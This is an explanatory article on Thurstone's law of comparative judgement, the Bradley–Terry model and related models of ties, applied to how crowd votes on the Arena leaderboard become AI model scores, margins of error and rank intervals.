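# Thurstonian models and the reliability of AI model rankings from human votes

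## How people's votes become a ranking of AI models

Thurstonian models are statistical models of choice that turn many judgements of the form "this one is better than that one" into a score for each item. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone published the first such model in 1927 as the law of comparative judgement, and people have since used related models to rate chess players and exam scripts. Their most visible use today is in ranking AI systems. On public leaderboards, people compare two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. These votes are used to calculate a score for each system, with a margin of error.

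The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. The text ranking that Arena (2026) published on 22 November covered 427 systems and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon stood first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. Whether a seven-point lead means anything depends on how Arena converts votes into points and how voters behave.

### One vote

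A visitor to Arena types their own prompt, and the site shows answers from two AI models side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explained in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the platform, the visitor can continue the conversation until they have a preference. They then vote for either answer, call a tie, or press "both are bad" if neither answer is good enough. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, then draws a new pair for the next prompt. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes that people cast after seeing the names do not count towards the ranking, and anyone may vote as often as they like.

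Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed the public log of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. The log holds about 1.8 million "battles" from some 492,000 voter identifiers. Each identifier comes from a network address, so people in the same office or household may share one. Voters pressed "both are bad" in 17.0% of battles and "tie" in 18.7%. The remaining 64% or so are decisive votes, meaning votes for one of the two answers.

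Visitors write their own prompts, so two people who vote on the same pair of systems have usually read different answers to different questions. A vote therefore reflects the quality of the two systems, the question, chance variation in their answers, and the voter's taste.

### Why Arena asks for comparisons and not marks

Marks out of ten are hard to compare because one person's seven is another person's nine, and a public website cannot train its visitors to a common standard. Chiang and colleagues gave this as their reason for asking only which answer is better. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, likewise note that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different people. Even one person's scale can shift from day to day, according to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017).

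In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) set seven tasks on Amazon's crowd-work site Mechanical Turk. Each task had 100 people, randomly assigned either to put a number on every item or to pick the larger of two. The researchers then converted the numbers into choices so that they could compare the groups. People who estimated distances between cities in numbers got the order wrong 46% of the time and took 305 seconds, while people who picked the longer distance were wrong 17% of the time and took 84 seconds. Picking did better on all seven tasks, but only slightly for advertising taglines (29% against 31%). Taglines have no right answer, so these figures measure disagreement between people, and chatbot answers are often more like taglines than distances.

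A more recent test on a matter of taste found a clearer gap between comparisons and marks. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had fifteen experts both mark and compare Chinese paintings. The same five experts used both methods within each category. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the marks. Agreement was still higher for the comparisons when the researchers evened out the number of judgements.

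A drawback of comparisons is that a decisive vote shows which answer the voter preferred but not how good either one is. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, gives the example of a poor method that beats a very poor one by a wide margin. The system at the top of a leaderboard could likewise be excellent or merely the least bad. Only the "both are bad" button records anything about absolute quality.

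### From uneven comparisons to one score

Systems don't all meet each other equally often, so ranking them by their share of wins would favor those that mostly faced weak opponents. The 427 systems on Arena's list make 90,951 possible pairs, and even if nine million votes were spread evenly, each pair would get only about 100. The actual spread is far from even because, under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, new and leading systems come up more often. Arena also retires older systems, which then never meet later arrivals. Among the 106 systems of fixed version that Chen and colleagues studied, voters saw only 2,231 of the 5,565 possible pairs.

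The solution is to use votes on some pairs to help compare others. In an example from Goldberger and Rudi, A beats B, C beats D, and then B beats C. Nobody has compared A with D, but A now looks better than D because B's win over C raises the estimate for B, and therefore for A, while C's loss lowers the estimates for C and D.

Statisticians give each system a latent score, a single number that is inferred from the votes rather than observed directly. A model of choice is a formula that converts the difference between two systems' scores into the probability that one beats the other. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Thurstone's formula was the first, and Arena uses a closely related one, the Bradley–Terry model.

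The model uses 427 scores, one per system, in place of 90,951 separate win rates. It assumes that one score per system is enough, which may be false. If a system does better against one particular rival than its record against everyone else would suggest, no choice of scores can reproduce that.

Predicted win rates depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every system's score leaves them unchanged. Shah and colleagues point out that the votes must also link all the systems together. If two groups of systems never met, votes within each group couldn't show how one group ranks relative to the other.

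Chen and colleagues express Arena ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-rated model. With the seven-point gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, the higher-rated model would win about 51 times in 100.

### What a margin of error means

Suppose 100 people choose between two systems and the votes split 55 to 45. A fair coin tossed 100 times produces a split at least that uneven about 37% of the time, so the votes are quite compatible with two equally good systems. The usual 95% confidence interval for the true win rate runs from about 45% to 65%. With 1,000 votes and the same percentage split, it would run from 52% to 58%, and the favourite would be clear. If the win rate is 51%, it takes nearly 10,000 votes between the two systems before the interval excludes 50%.

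A confidence interval is a range that a fixed procedure produces from the data. How far we can trust the procedure depends on its coverage. If we collected the 100 votes afresh many times and computed an interval each time, coverage would be the share of those intervals that contained the true value. For a valid 95% interval, that share is 95%.

The same ideas apply to latent scores as to win rates. In mid-November 2026 Arena gave its leader a score of 1526 ± 10 based on 4,273 votes, and the runner-up 1522 ± 5 based on 20,779. The runner-up had nearly five times as many votes and an interval half as wide, much as with the coin, where halving the width takes four times as many tosses. Arena also lists a "rank spread" (the general term is rank interval), which is the range of positions a system could hold given the uncertainty in the scores. It ran from 1 to 3 for each of the top two systems,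 and from 9 to 50 for a system in 24th place with 3,995 votes.

Nobody can check the coverage of these intervals directly because the true scores are unknown, so Chiang and colleagues ran a simulation. They invented a set of true scores, generated artificial votes from them, computed the intervals and counted how often these contained the invented scores. Coverage was about what it should be. This is good evidence that the arithmetic works, but no evidence that real voters follow the formula, because the artificial votes were generated from it.

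The standard interval treats votes as independent, like coin tosses, but they may not be. In the log that Chen and colleagues studied, the busiest 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes on fixed-version systems. In an extreme case, ten people might cast ten votes each, with each person choosing the same system every time. Those hundred votes would contain only ten independent choices, and an interval that allowed for this would be about three times as wide as the standard one.

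### Four meanings of "consistent"

People who ask whether voters are consistent can have quite different things in mind. Chatbot voting offers an example of each:

- The same person repeats a judgement. In an experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%.
- Different people agree. Graduate students at Berkeley who re-judged a sample of Arena battles for Chiang and colleagues agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time.
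- Choices do not run in circles, with A over B, B over C and yet C over A. Human judges in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) fell short of this, and were least consistent on the harder questions.
- Standards stay fixed over time. Chen and colleagues found that they did not: for the same pairs of unchanged systems, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month.

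These failures harm the ranking in different ways. Someone who wavers between two close answers adds noise, which models of choice allow for and more votes average out. The repeat experiment, though small, fits this account. People made the same choice again 74% of the time when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

Vote totals alone can't distinguish lasting disagreement between people from random guessing. If half of all voters always preferred the longer answer and the other half always preferred the shorter one, the votes would split evenly, as they would if everyone were guessing, even though each voter would repeat their judgements perfectly. The resulting score gap of zero would be right for the group as a whole but wrong for each person in it, and a different mix of voters would change it.

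If majorities prefer model A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of single scores can match all three preferences. An occasional circle like this in one person's choices may be only a mistake.

Drifting standards seem to do the least harm to a ranking. Voters became harder to please from January to August 2024, when "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs rose by 1.91 points a month, but the stronger system's share of decisive votes showed no trend. That share was less stable in 2023, falling by as much as nine points in the first months of the log, when votes were few, before it levelled off. Chen and colleagues caution that a pooled share can hide opposite movements in individual pairs.

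### Three questions about a ranking

A reader who sees "1526 ± 10" may take the margin as an answer to any of three questions.

Confidence intervals are designed to show whether the order of the models would change with more votes from the same pool of visitors who type the same mix of prompts.

A ranking can change with the voters and the prompts they write. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and 77% of the early conversations were in English. The mix of prompts can matter a great deal. In a small test with 30 prompts per topic and an AI judge in place of human voters, they found that GPT-4 beat the open system Llama-2-70b-chat 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53.3% of the time on film recommendations. If programmers left the site and film lovers joined it, the gap between the two systems would shrink even though neither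 had changed. According to Arena's FAQ, visitors' votes make the leaderboard "more reliable and representative". More votes from the same pool narrow the intervals but don't make the pool more representative.

Judging whether a popular system is accurate or safe requires evidence beyond the votes, such as tests with known answers. The Berkeley students, who were told to check facts with a search engine, preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13b in 87% and 89% of battles, compared with 81% for the original voters. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference in agreement to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, and they acknowledged that their study covered helpfulness but not safety. The following sections set accuracy and safety aside and test whether the ranking would hold with more votes or with different voters and prompts.

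## Thurstone's law of comparative judgement and the Bradley–Terry model

A judge who compares the same two handwriting samples on different days will sometimes change their mind about which is better. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) used this inconsistency to measure how far apart the samples are in perceived quality. A judge who always preferred the first sample would reveal only the order of the two. If they prefer it 60 times in 100, the samples must be closer together than if they prefer it 95 times in 100. The law gives the exact formula relating the vote share to the distance.

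### The law in four steps

Each time a judge looks at an item, they form an impression whose strength varies from one occasion to the next. Thurstone called whatever produces the impression the discriminal process, and left open whether it is mental, neural or chemical. The strength varies around the item's latent score, s, with a standard deviation, σ, that is specific to the item. Thurstone called σ the item's discriminal dispersion.

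1. The impressions of items 1 and 2 are random draws from normal distributions (bell curves) centred on s₁ and s₂, with spreads σ₁ and σ₂.
2. The judge chooses item 1 whenever its impression is the stronger one, so that the difference between the two impressions is positive.
3. The difference also follows a normal distribution. Its average is s₁ − s₂. Its standard deviation, the comparison spread, is √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂), where ρ is the correlation between the two impressions in the same judgement.
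4. The chance of a positive difference depends on how many comparison spreads separate the two scores:

P(1 beats 2) = Φ( (s₁ − s₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) )

The function Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, and Φ(1) is about 84%.

Suppose that item 1 scores half a unit more than item 2 and that each has a spread of 1. If the impressions are uncorrelated, the comparison spread is 1.41 and item 1 wins 64% of the time. If their correlation is 0.75, the comparison spread is 0.71 and item 1 wins 76% of the time, even though the scores are the same. A vote share therefore measures the score gap relative to the comparison spread.

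Thurstone treated the normal distribution of a single judge's impressions of an item as a definition rather than an assumption. Nobody can observe the judge's scale of excellence, so Thurstone could space it in whatever way made the impressions normal. This definition can still be tested, because a spacing that makes impressions of one item normal must do the same for neighbouring items. He suggested trying triangular and other distributions to see whether they fitted worse, and kept the normal curve because it agreed closely with his data.

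### From one judge to a crowd

Thurstone set out five versions of the law. Case I is the full formula for one judge who compares every pair many times. If each pair has its own correlation, there are more unknowns than vote shares, so Thurstone assumed one correlation for the whole set. He then needed at least five items to solve for the unknowns. Five items form ten pairs, which give ten vote shares for nine unknowns: four scores, four spreads and the correlation. The fifth item's score is the zero point of the scale, and its spread is the unit.

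Case II keeps the formula but replaces the many judgements of one person with single judgements by many people. All crowdsourced voting relies on this substitution, which is hard to avoid because few people would judge the same pair hundreds of times, and those who did would start to remember their answers.

In Case I, σ measures how much one person's judgements vary when they repeat the same comparison. In Case II, it also includes rater heterogeneity, the lasting differences between people. Vote totals alone are not enough to separate these two sources of variation.

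The normal distribution also becomes an assumption here. Thurstone thought it was probably safe for a group of people lifting weights, but less certain for handwriting or English composition. He accepted it for practical purposes unless the group was "split in some curious way" by people's biases about certain features of the writing. Chatbot voters could well split this way over long answers or heavy formatting. The distribution of their impressions would then have two peaks, and its average might describe few of the voters.

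Arena's votes are even further from Case II. Thurstone had each judge compare every pair of the same specimens once, whereas a visitor to Arena sees only a few pairs, usually on their own questions. The "impression" a system makes therefore varies with the questions and the system's answers as well as with the voters, so Thurstone's caution about handwriting applies more strongly to Arena.

### Three simplifications

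Case III adds the assumption that the two impressions in a judgement are uncorrelated. Thurstone noted that a judge in a generous mood thinks better of both specimens, which makes the correlation positive, while a very fine specimen can make the one beside it look worse, which makes the correlation negative. He expected this contrast effect to be slight for complicated things like handwriting and children's drawings, so he thought it safe to assume zero correlation for them.

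Case IV also assumes that the items' spreads don't differ greatly, preferably with none more than about 50% larger than another. The comparison spread is then close to 0.707 × (σ₁ + σ₂), which makes the equations linear. For spreads of 1 and 1.5, this approximation gives 1.77 instead of the exact 1.80. The simpler arithmetic mattered when people did the sums by hand, and Thurstone expected this version to be the most useful.

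Case V assumes that all the spreads are equal. Every pair then has the same comparison spread, and the score gap is 1.414σ times the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the vote share. Thurstone recommended this version only for rough work and warned, "This assumption should not be made without experimental test." He later proposed a criterion for choosing between Cases III and V in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*. He used Case V with a group of observers in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*.

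Case V became the most widely used version, and it needs half as many numbers as Case III. For a list as long as Arena's, with 427 systems, Case V needs 426 numbers, while Case III needs 852 (a score and a spread for each system, less the two that fix the zero point and the unit).

### Mosteller's corrections and his test

Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons*, showed that Case V requires only that all pairs have the same correlation, not that the correlation be zero. A common correlation ρ makes every comparison spread σ√(2(1 − ρ)). Since this is the same for all pairs and the unit of the scale is arbitrary, the scores do not change. Mosteller called this "a great easing of conditions", since one can easily imagine attitude questions with correlations of 0.34, 0.38 and 0.42, but hardly a set with none.

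A voter's good mood doesn't affect the comparison if it raises their opinion of both answers equally, because it cancels out in the difference. But the ranking can be wrong if opinions of the two answers are more strongly correlated for some pairs than for others.

Unequal spreads are a separate problem. In the second part of the work, Mosteller found that when a single item has an unusual spread, Case V misplaces that item but spaces the others properly. An AI system that answers some questions very well and others very badly might be such an item.

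The third part gives a test of whether Case V fits. The analyst estimates the scores and uses them to predict a win rate for every pair. The analyst then transforms the predicted and observed rates so that the differences between them are comparable across pairs, and adds up the squared differences. If the total is much larger than chance would produce, the model is wrong.

Mosteller tried the test on the 1948 American League baseball season, in which each pair of the eight teams played about 22 games. The largest discrepancy was between Philadelphia and St. Louis. Philadelphia won 18 of their 22 games, or 82%, while the scores implied 65%. The overall discrepancy was 14.8, well below the average of 21 expected if the model is correct.

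Further baseball data usually fitted the model too well, possibly because each pair of teams divided its games between the two home grounds. If a team has a 75% chance of winning each home game and a 25% chance of winning each away game, and plays equally many of both, it wins half its games on average, but its number of wins varies less than the number of heads in as many coin tosses. Leaving out home advantage could therefore make the fit look better than it should.

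The test can also miss serious failures. Mosteller calculated how often it would detect a failure among three closely matched items, where one true win rate differed by 12.5 percentage points from the rate implied by the other two. With 48 comparisons per pair and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test would detect this only 16% of the time. With 100 comparisons per pair, it would do so about 30% of the time. The test is also unlikely to detect an item with an unusual spread if its score is near the middle of the range. A good fit on sparse data is therefore weak evidence that raters behave as Case V requires.

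### The Bradley–Terry model

Ernst Zermelo devised a rival formula for chess in the late 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Each item has a positive strength π, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths:

P(1 beats 2) = π₁ / (π₁ + π₂)

In the Bradley–Terry model, an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 2 three times in five. The latent score is the logarithm of the strength, so the log-odds that one item beats another equal the difference between their scores. The logistic curve therefore replaces Thurstone's Φ.

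Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) collected more than a dozen derivations of this formula in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*. One starts from the requirement that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 3 to 2 in each case, so the odds that A beats C must be 9 to 4, a 69.2% chance. On the Elo scale, A stands 70 points above B and 141 points above C. This is the one-score rule, under which the win odds between any two systems follow from one score each, so log-odds add along a chain.

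Hamilton and colleagues use an argument from Thomas Jech to make the rule intuitive. Suppose A and C can be compared only through B. A counts as the winner over C if A beats B and B beats C, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. C counts as the winner if both results go the other way, which happens 16% of the time. Mixed results are ignored, so the odds are 36 to 16, which is again 9 to 4.

When the number of comparisons between each pair of items is fixed, Bradley–Terry scores depend only on each item's total number of wins. For example, if three votes run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, reversing all three still leaves each item with one win from those votes. The fitted scores stay the same, so they can't show which way the circle ran.

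Thurstone's law cannot produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each more than half the time. Even in Case I, the item with the higher score wins more than half the time, because the comparison spread is always positive. Case V and Bradley–Terry also require that if A beats B and B beats C more than half the time, A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, call this property strong stochastic transitivity and give rock–paper–scissors as a case where it fails. They also note that the standard Bradley–Terry model is now a baseline for ranking language models.

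*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) identifies two well-known rating systems, Elo and TrueSkill, as members of the same family. Elo, used in chess, predicts each game's result from the gap between the players' current ratings, then adjusts those ratings after the game. TrueSkill, made for video games, treats each player's performance as normally distributed, as in Thurstone's model, and tracks the remaining uncertainty about that player's skill.

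### Luce's axiom and where the two models meet

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the Bradley–Terry formula for choices between two options from his choice axiom, without referring to impressions. The axiom requires the relative odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same whatever else is on offer. If someone is twice as likely to choose coffee as tea when these are the only drinks, that must still be true when milk is also available.

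Luce's axiom concerns only observable choices, while Thurstone's theory concerns a hidden process. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, compared the two using models in which every item's impression varies independently and in the same way around its score. He showed that, for choices between two items, such a model exactly matches Luce's axiom if and only if the difference between two impressions follows a logistic distribution. In Case V that difference follows a normal distribution, so Case V and Bradley–Terry are not quite the same model.

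One way to get logistic differences is to give each impression a double exponential distribution, a lopsided curve that also describes the largest of many random values. Hamilton and colleagues explain that an impression tends towards a normal distribution, and so leads to Thurstone's model, if it is the average of many small stimuli, but leads to Bradley–Terry if it is the strongest of them.

Yellott proved that other distributions of impressions can also produce logistic differences. Votes on pairs therefore cannot establish that the double exponential is the right one, but choices among three items can, because only the double exponential then satisfies the axiom. He derived the same distribution from a weaker principle. If a person may take one drink from a table with a coffee, a tea and a milk, the chance that they take coffee should stay the same when the host puts out five identical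 cups of each instead. Among models of this type, only the one with double exponential impressions guarantees this.

Yellott found that Case V is an exception, because no other model of this type makes exactly the same predictions for pairs. In principle, votes from Arena's two-way battles could therefore be used to distinguish normal impressions from double exponential ones. But the two models' predictions are so close that this would take a great many votes, and the difference hardly matters for the ranking.

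### Which assumptions change the predictions

Take the same three systems, with A beating B 60% of the time and B beating C 60% of the time. In Case V, a 60% share corresponds to 0.253 comparison spreads. Two such gaps make 0.507, and Φ(0.507) is 69.4%. The other models give different answers from the same two vote shares:

| Model | How often A beats C |
|---|---|
| Case V (normal noise) | 69.4% |
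| Bradley–Terry (logistic noise) | 69.2% |
| Threshold model of Dawkins, as given by Yellott (sharply peaked noise) | 68.0% |
| Normal noise, but C's own spread is twice that of A or B | 66.0% |
| Normal noise, but A's and C's impressions have a correlation of 0.5 and the other pairs have none | 76.3% |

The first two rows differ by 0.15 percentage points. Even if the other two win rates were known exactly, it would take about 360,000 votes between A and C to shrink the margin of error to that difference. The correlation in the last row changes the prediction by seven percentage points, and 200 votes are enough to bring the margin of error below that.

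Hamilton and colleagues report that, in practice, the fitted normal and logistic models "are usually very similar", and cite Hal Stern's *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992) in support. *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage* (2018) likewise found little practical reason to prefer one to the other. Stern's earlier paper, *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (1990), shows how closely the two are related by treating a comparison as a race to score a set number of points. A race to one point gives the Bradley–Terry model, and longer races give models ever closer to Thurstone's.

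The two models' predictions differ noticeably when contests are lopsided. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that C will beat A once in 82 contests, and Case V predicts once in about 190. The choice of curve would therefore matter more for a leaderboard that often matched its best systems with its worst than for comparisons among closely matched leaders.

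Unequal spreads also distort the distances Case V estimates. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone imagined three specimens, A, B and C, each with a spread one and a half times that of the one before. The gap between B and C is one and a half times the gap between A and B, but Case V would make the two gaps equal because B beats A and C beats B in the same share of judgements, 71%.

Pooled votes can break the one-score rule even when every voter obeys it, because voters differ. Suppose that half the voters choose A over B 90% of the time and are evenly split between B and C, each voter choosing either one half the time. The other half choose evenly between A and B but choose B over C 90% of the time. By the one-score rule, both groups choose A over C 90% of the time. Across all voters, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Bradley–Terry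 would predict 84.5% for the third figure from the first two. Thurstone warned about this sort of split in Case II, and collecting more votes would not remove it.

The independence discussed so far is between the two impressions within one judgement. The usual margin of error also assumes that votes are independent of each other. Cattelan observed in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) that this assumption may fail when one person makes several comparisons. If the people who vote often are a fair sample of the crowd, the scores can still be right on average even though the margin of error is too small.

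### What votes cannot reveal

Pairwise votes cannot determine a zero point for the scores, because the predictions depend only on differences between scores. As Cattelan notes, two people can express identical preferences even if one likes all the items and the other dislikes them all.

The unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every score and every spread leaves all the win rates the same. This makes it risky to compare gaps across leaderboards. Suppose one site attracts careful voters and another attracts hasty ones whose impressions vary twice as much. Case V would then give gaps half as large on the second site, even if the systems and the typical impressions they made were the same on both.

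Votes also cannot determine the full set of correlations. Arena's 427 systems form 90,951 pairs, which give at most 90,951 win rates, but the unrestricted law has a separate correlation for each pair, plus the scores and spreads. Mosteller called the completely general problem "hopeless". Tsai (2000), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models*, adds that even Cases III and V are not unique descriptions of paired comparisons, because other patterns of spread and correlation produce the same votes. Yellott found that if analysts allow the impressions to be correlated, no choice experiment can identify their distribution.

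Analysts can restrict the pattern of correlations in advance, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) does. The results then depend partly on the restriction. Such a model can show that some correlation improves the fit, but not that the fitted correlations are the only ones consistent with the votes.

### Ties

Thurstone's judges had to choose one item from each pair. In the Arena log from 2023 and 2024, however, voters declined to pick a winner in more than a third of battles, so a model of all the votes must account for ties.

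The simplest account is that a judge declares a tie when the difference between the two impressions falls below a threshold and is too small to notice. W. A. Glenn and Herbert David added a threshold to Thurstone's model in 1960, and P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added one to the Bradley–Terry model in 1967. In the Rao–Kupper version, item 1 wins with probability π₁ / (π₁ + θπ₂), where θ is at least 1 and a larger θ means more ties.

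In 1970, Roger Davidson instead gave ties a weight of their own, so that wins for item 1, wins for item 2 and ties occur in the proportions π₁ : π₂ : ν√(π₁π₂). The number ν sets how common ties are, and they become rarer as the gap between the items grows. According to Agresti (1992), all three papers illustrated their models with the same experiment, in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon.

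Suppose that equal systems tie 20% of the time, which requires θ = 1.5 in Rao and Kupper's model and ν = 0.5 in Davidson's, and that one system is three times as strong as another. After rounding, Davidson's model predicts 62% wins, 18% ties and 21% losses for the stronger system, while Rao and Kupper's predicts 67%, 15% and 18%. Among decisive votes, the stronger system's odds of winning are exactly 3 to 1 in Davidson's model, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and about 3.7 to 1 in Rao and Kupper's.

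An analyst who discards ties will still get the correct scores if Davidson is right, because the decisive votes obey the one-score rule. If Rao and Kupper's threshold model is right, the decisive votes exaggerate the gaps, and their log-odds no longer add exactly along a chain. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) traces this difference to Luce's axiom, which Davidson started from and the threshold model violates. When all pairs meet equally often, Davidson's model produces the same ranking as the familiar sports scoring of two points for a win and one for a tie, according to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014).

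The treatment of ties may have little effect in practice. Cattelan analysed the preferences of 303 students in Vienna among six European universities. Of those who compared London with Paris, 186 chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. With the lowest-ranked university, Stockholm, fixed at zero, counting each undecided answer as half a vote for each university gave London a score of 0.982, and a threshold model gave it 0.998. The other scores differed by 0.005 or less between the two methods, and the ranking stayed the same.

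Ties between chatbots may be harder to model. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* found that a single tie parameter could not describe the ties between all pairs, and gave the systems their own tie parameters. A tie in these models means that two answers are close, but a voter who presses Arena's "both are bad" button is judging them against an absolute standard. The models cannot represent that standard because they use only the differences between scores, which do not fix a zero point.

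### What the models assume about raters

A leaderboard score from Case V or the Bradley–Terry model rests on these assumptions:

| Assumption | What it means for raters | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| One score per system | Raters judge all systems on a single scale of quality | No set of scores can match a circle of majorities |
| A crowd can stand in for one judge (Case II) | Raters' impressions of a system gather around one value, without opposing camps | The crowd can break the one-score rule even if every rater obeys it |
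| Equal correlations (zero in Case III; any common value, as Mosteller showed) | Whatever changes a rater's opinion of one answer is linked equally closely to their opinion of any rival | Votes are more one-sided than the scores predict for some pairs and less so for others |
| Equal spreads (Case V) | Raters' impressions vary as much for one system as for any other | The score of a system with an unusual spread is wrong |
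| Normal or logistic noise | Very large swings in opinion are rare | Little changes between close rivals, but predictions for lopsided pairs can be wrong |
| One rule for ties, where the model includes them | Raters are equally ready to call a tie for any two pairs with the same score gap | Predicted tie rates are wrong for some pairs, and scores may shift |
| Independent votes | A rater's earlier votes carry no extra information about their next one | Margins of error are usually too small, even if the scores are right |

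## How to compute confidence intervals for scores and for ranks

A leaderboard's scores and their margins of error both come from a maximum likelihood calculation. The scores are the values that make the recorded votes most probable. The faster that probability falls as the scores move away from these values, the smaller the margins of error.

### Fitting the scores

Let w_ij be the number of votes in which system i beat system j, and p_ij the win probability that a given set of scores implies. If votes are independent, the probability of the whole log is the product of the probabilities of the single votes. Its logarithm is a sum over pairs:

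log-likelihood = Σ [ w_ij log p_ij + w_ji log(1 − p_ij) ]

In the Bradley–Terry model, the slope of this sum with respect to one system's score is the number of votes the system won minus the number the scores predict. At the best scores, every slope is zero, so each system's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If one of two systems wins 60 of their 100 votes, the best gap between their scores is 70 Elo points, which predicts a 60% win rate.

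A system that has won all its votes has no finite best score, because raising its score always makes those wins more probable. Fang and colleagues give the exact condition for a finite solution, which Lester Ford proved in 1957: for every way of dividing the systems into two groups, each group must contain a system that has beaten a member of the other at least once.

Analysts can avoid infinite scores by adding a penalty that pulls all scores towards the average, but this affects rarely compared systems most. According to *Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* (Xia and Gu, 2026), the penalty shrinks a system's distance from the average to roughly h/(h + γ) of its unpenalised value, where γ is the strength of the penalty and h is about a quarter of the system's votes if its opponents are closely matched. With γ = 10, the penalty halves this distance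 for a system with 40 votes but reduces it by only about 1% for one with 4,000. An interval around the first system's penalised score would therefore be centred too close to the average.

### How many votes a score gap needs

For a single pair, the sharpness of the peak in the log-likelihood is n × p × (1 − p), where n is the number of decisive votes and p the win probability. Statisticians call this quantity the information, and the variance of the estimated score gap is one divided by it. Near 50–50 the information is n/4, so the standard error is 2/√n in log-odds. On the Elo scale, 400 points stand for a factor of ten in the odds, which makes one unit of log-odds 173.7 points. Therefore:

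standard error of a score gap ≈ 347/√n points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 681/√n points, to each side of the estimated gap. It excludes zero once this margin is smaller than the gap.

| Estimated gap (Elo points) | Win rate of the better system | Direct votes before a 95% interval excludes zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% | 116,000 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 18,500 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 |
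| 20 | 52.9% | 1,200 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 190 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 50 |

An organiser planning a study to detect a true gap of 2 points needs more than 116,000 votes. With that many, the interval excludes zero only when the estimated gap is above 2 points, which happens about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 237,000 votes.

Each vote on a lopsided pair gives less information. When one system wins ten times as often as the other, p(1 − p) is 0.083, compared with 0.25 for an evenly matched pair, so it takes three times as many votes to measure the gap in their scores equally well.

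### Why thinly connected systems have wide intervals

With many systems, the information forms a matrix. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) gives its entries for the Bradley–Terry model. Apart from a scale factor, the entry for a pair of systems is the negative of the information from votes between them, and each diagonal entry is the total information from one system's votes. The matrix therefore describes a network in which the systems are points and the votes between them are links of different strengths. *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024) finds the same structure in a wider class of models that do not require the logistic curve.

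*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) treats this network as an electrical circuit. Each link is a wire whose conductance is proportional to its information, and the variance of the score gap between two systems is the electrical resistance between them. Resistances therefore add along a chain, and conductances add across parallel routes.

Take three closely matched systems, A, B and C:

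- With 100 direct votes between A and C and no others, the standard error of their gap is 35 points.
- If A and C have never met but each has had 100 votes against B, it is 49 points.
- With both the direct votes and the route through B, it is 28 points.
- If A has had 10,000 votes against B, C has had only 100 against B, and A and C have never met, it is 35 points.

In the last case, A's thousands of votes hardly help, because all the information about C comes through one pairing with few votes. A new system on a leaderboard has a wide interval for the same reason, however many votes its rivals have.

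In a well-connected network, the resistance between two systems depends less on the exact routes between them. Han and colleagues show that when no pair meets more than once, the resistance is close to 1/d₁ + 1/d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of opponents each system has met. This suggests that, for closely matched systems, each contributes a standard error of about 347 points divided by the square root of its total votes. For Arena's top two in mid-November 2026, this rule gives margins of ±10 and ±5 points, the same as the published ones, and a gap of 4 ± 11 points between the two systems. The match with the published margins is partly luck, since the rule ignores ties and lopsided pairings.

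Separating two particular systems takes more votes when the evidence is indirect. Resolving a gap of 2 points takes 116,000 votes directly between the two systems. Through well-measured opponents, each system needs about 232,000 votes, which is four times as many in total, but these votes also help to place both systems relative to all the others.

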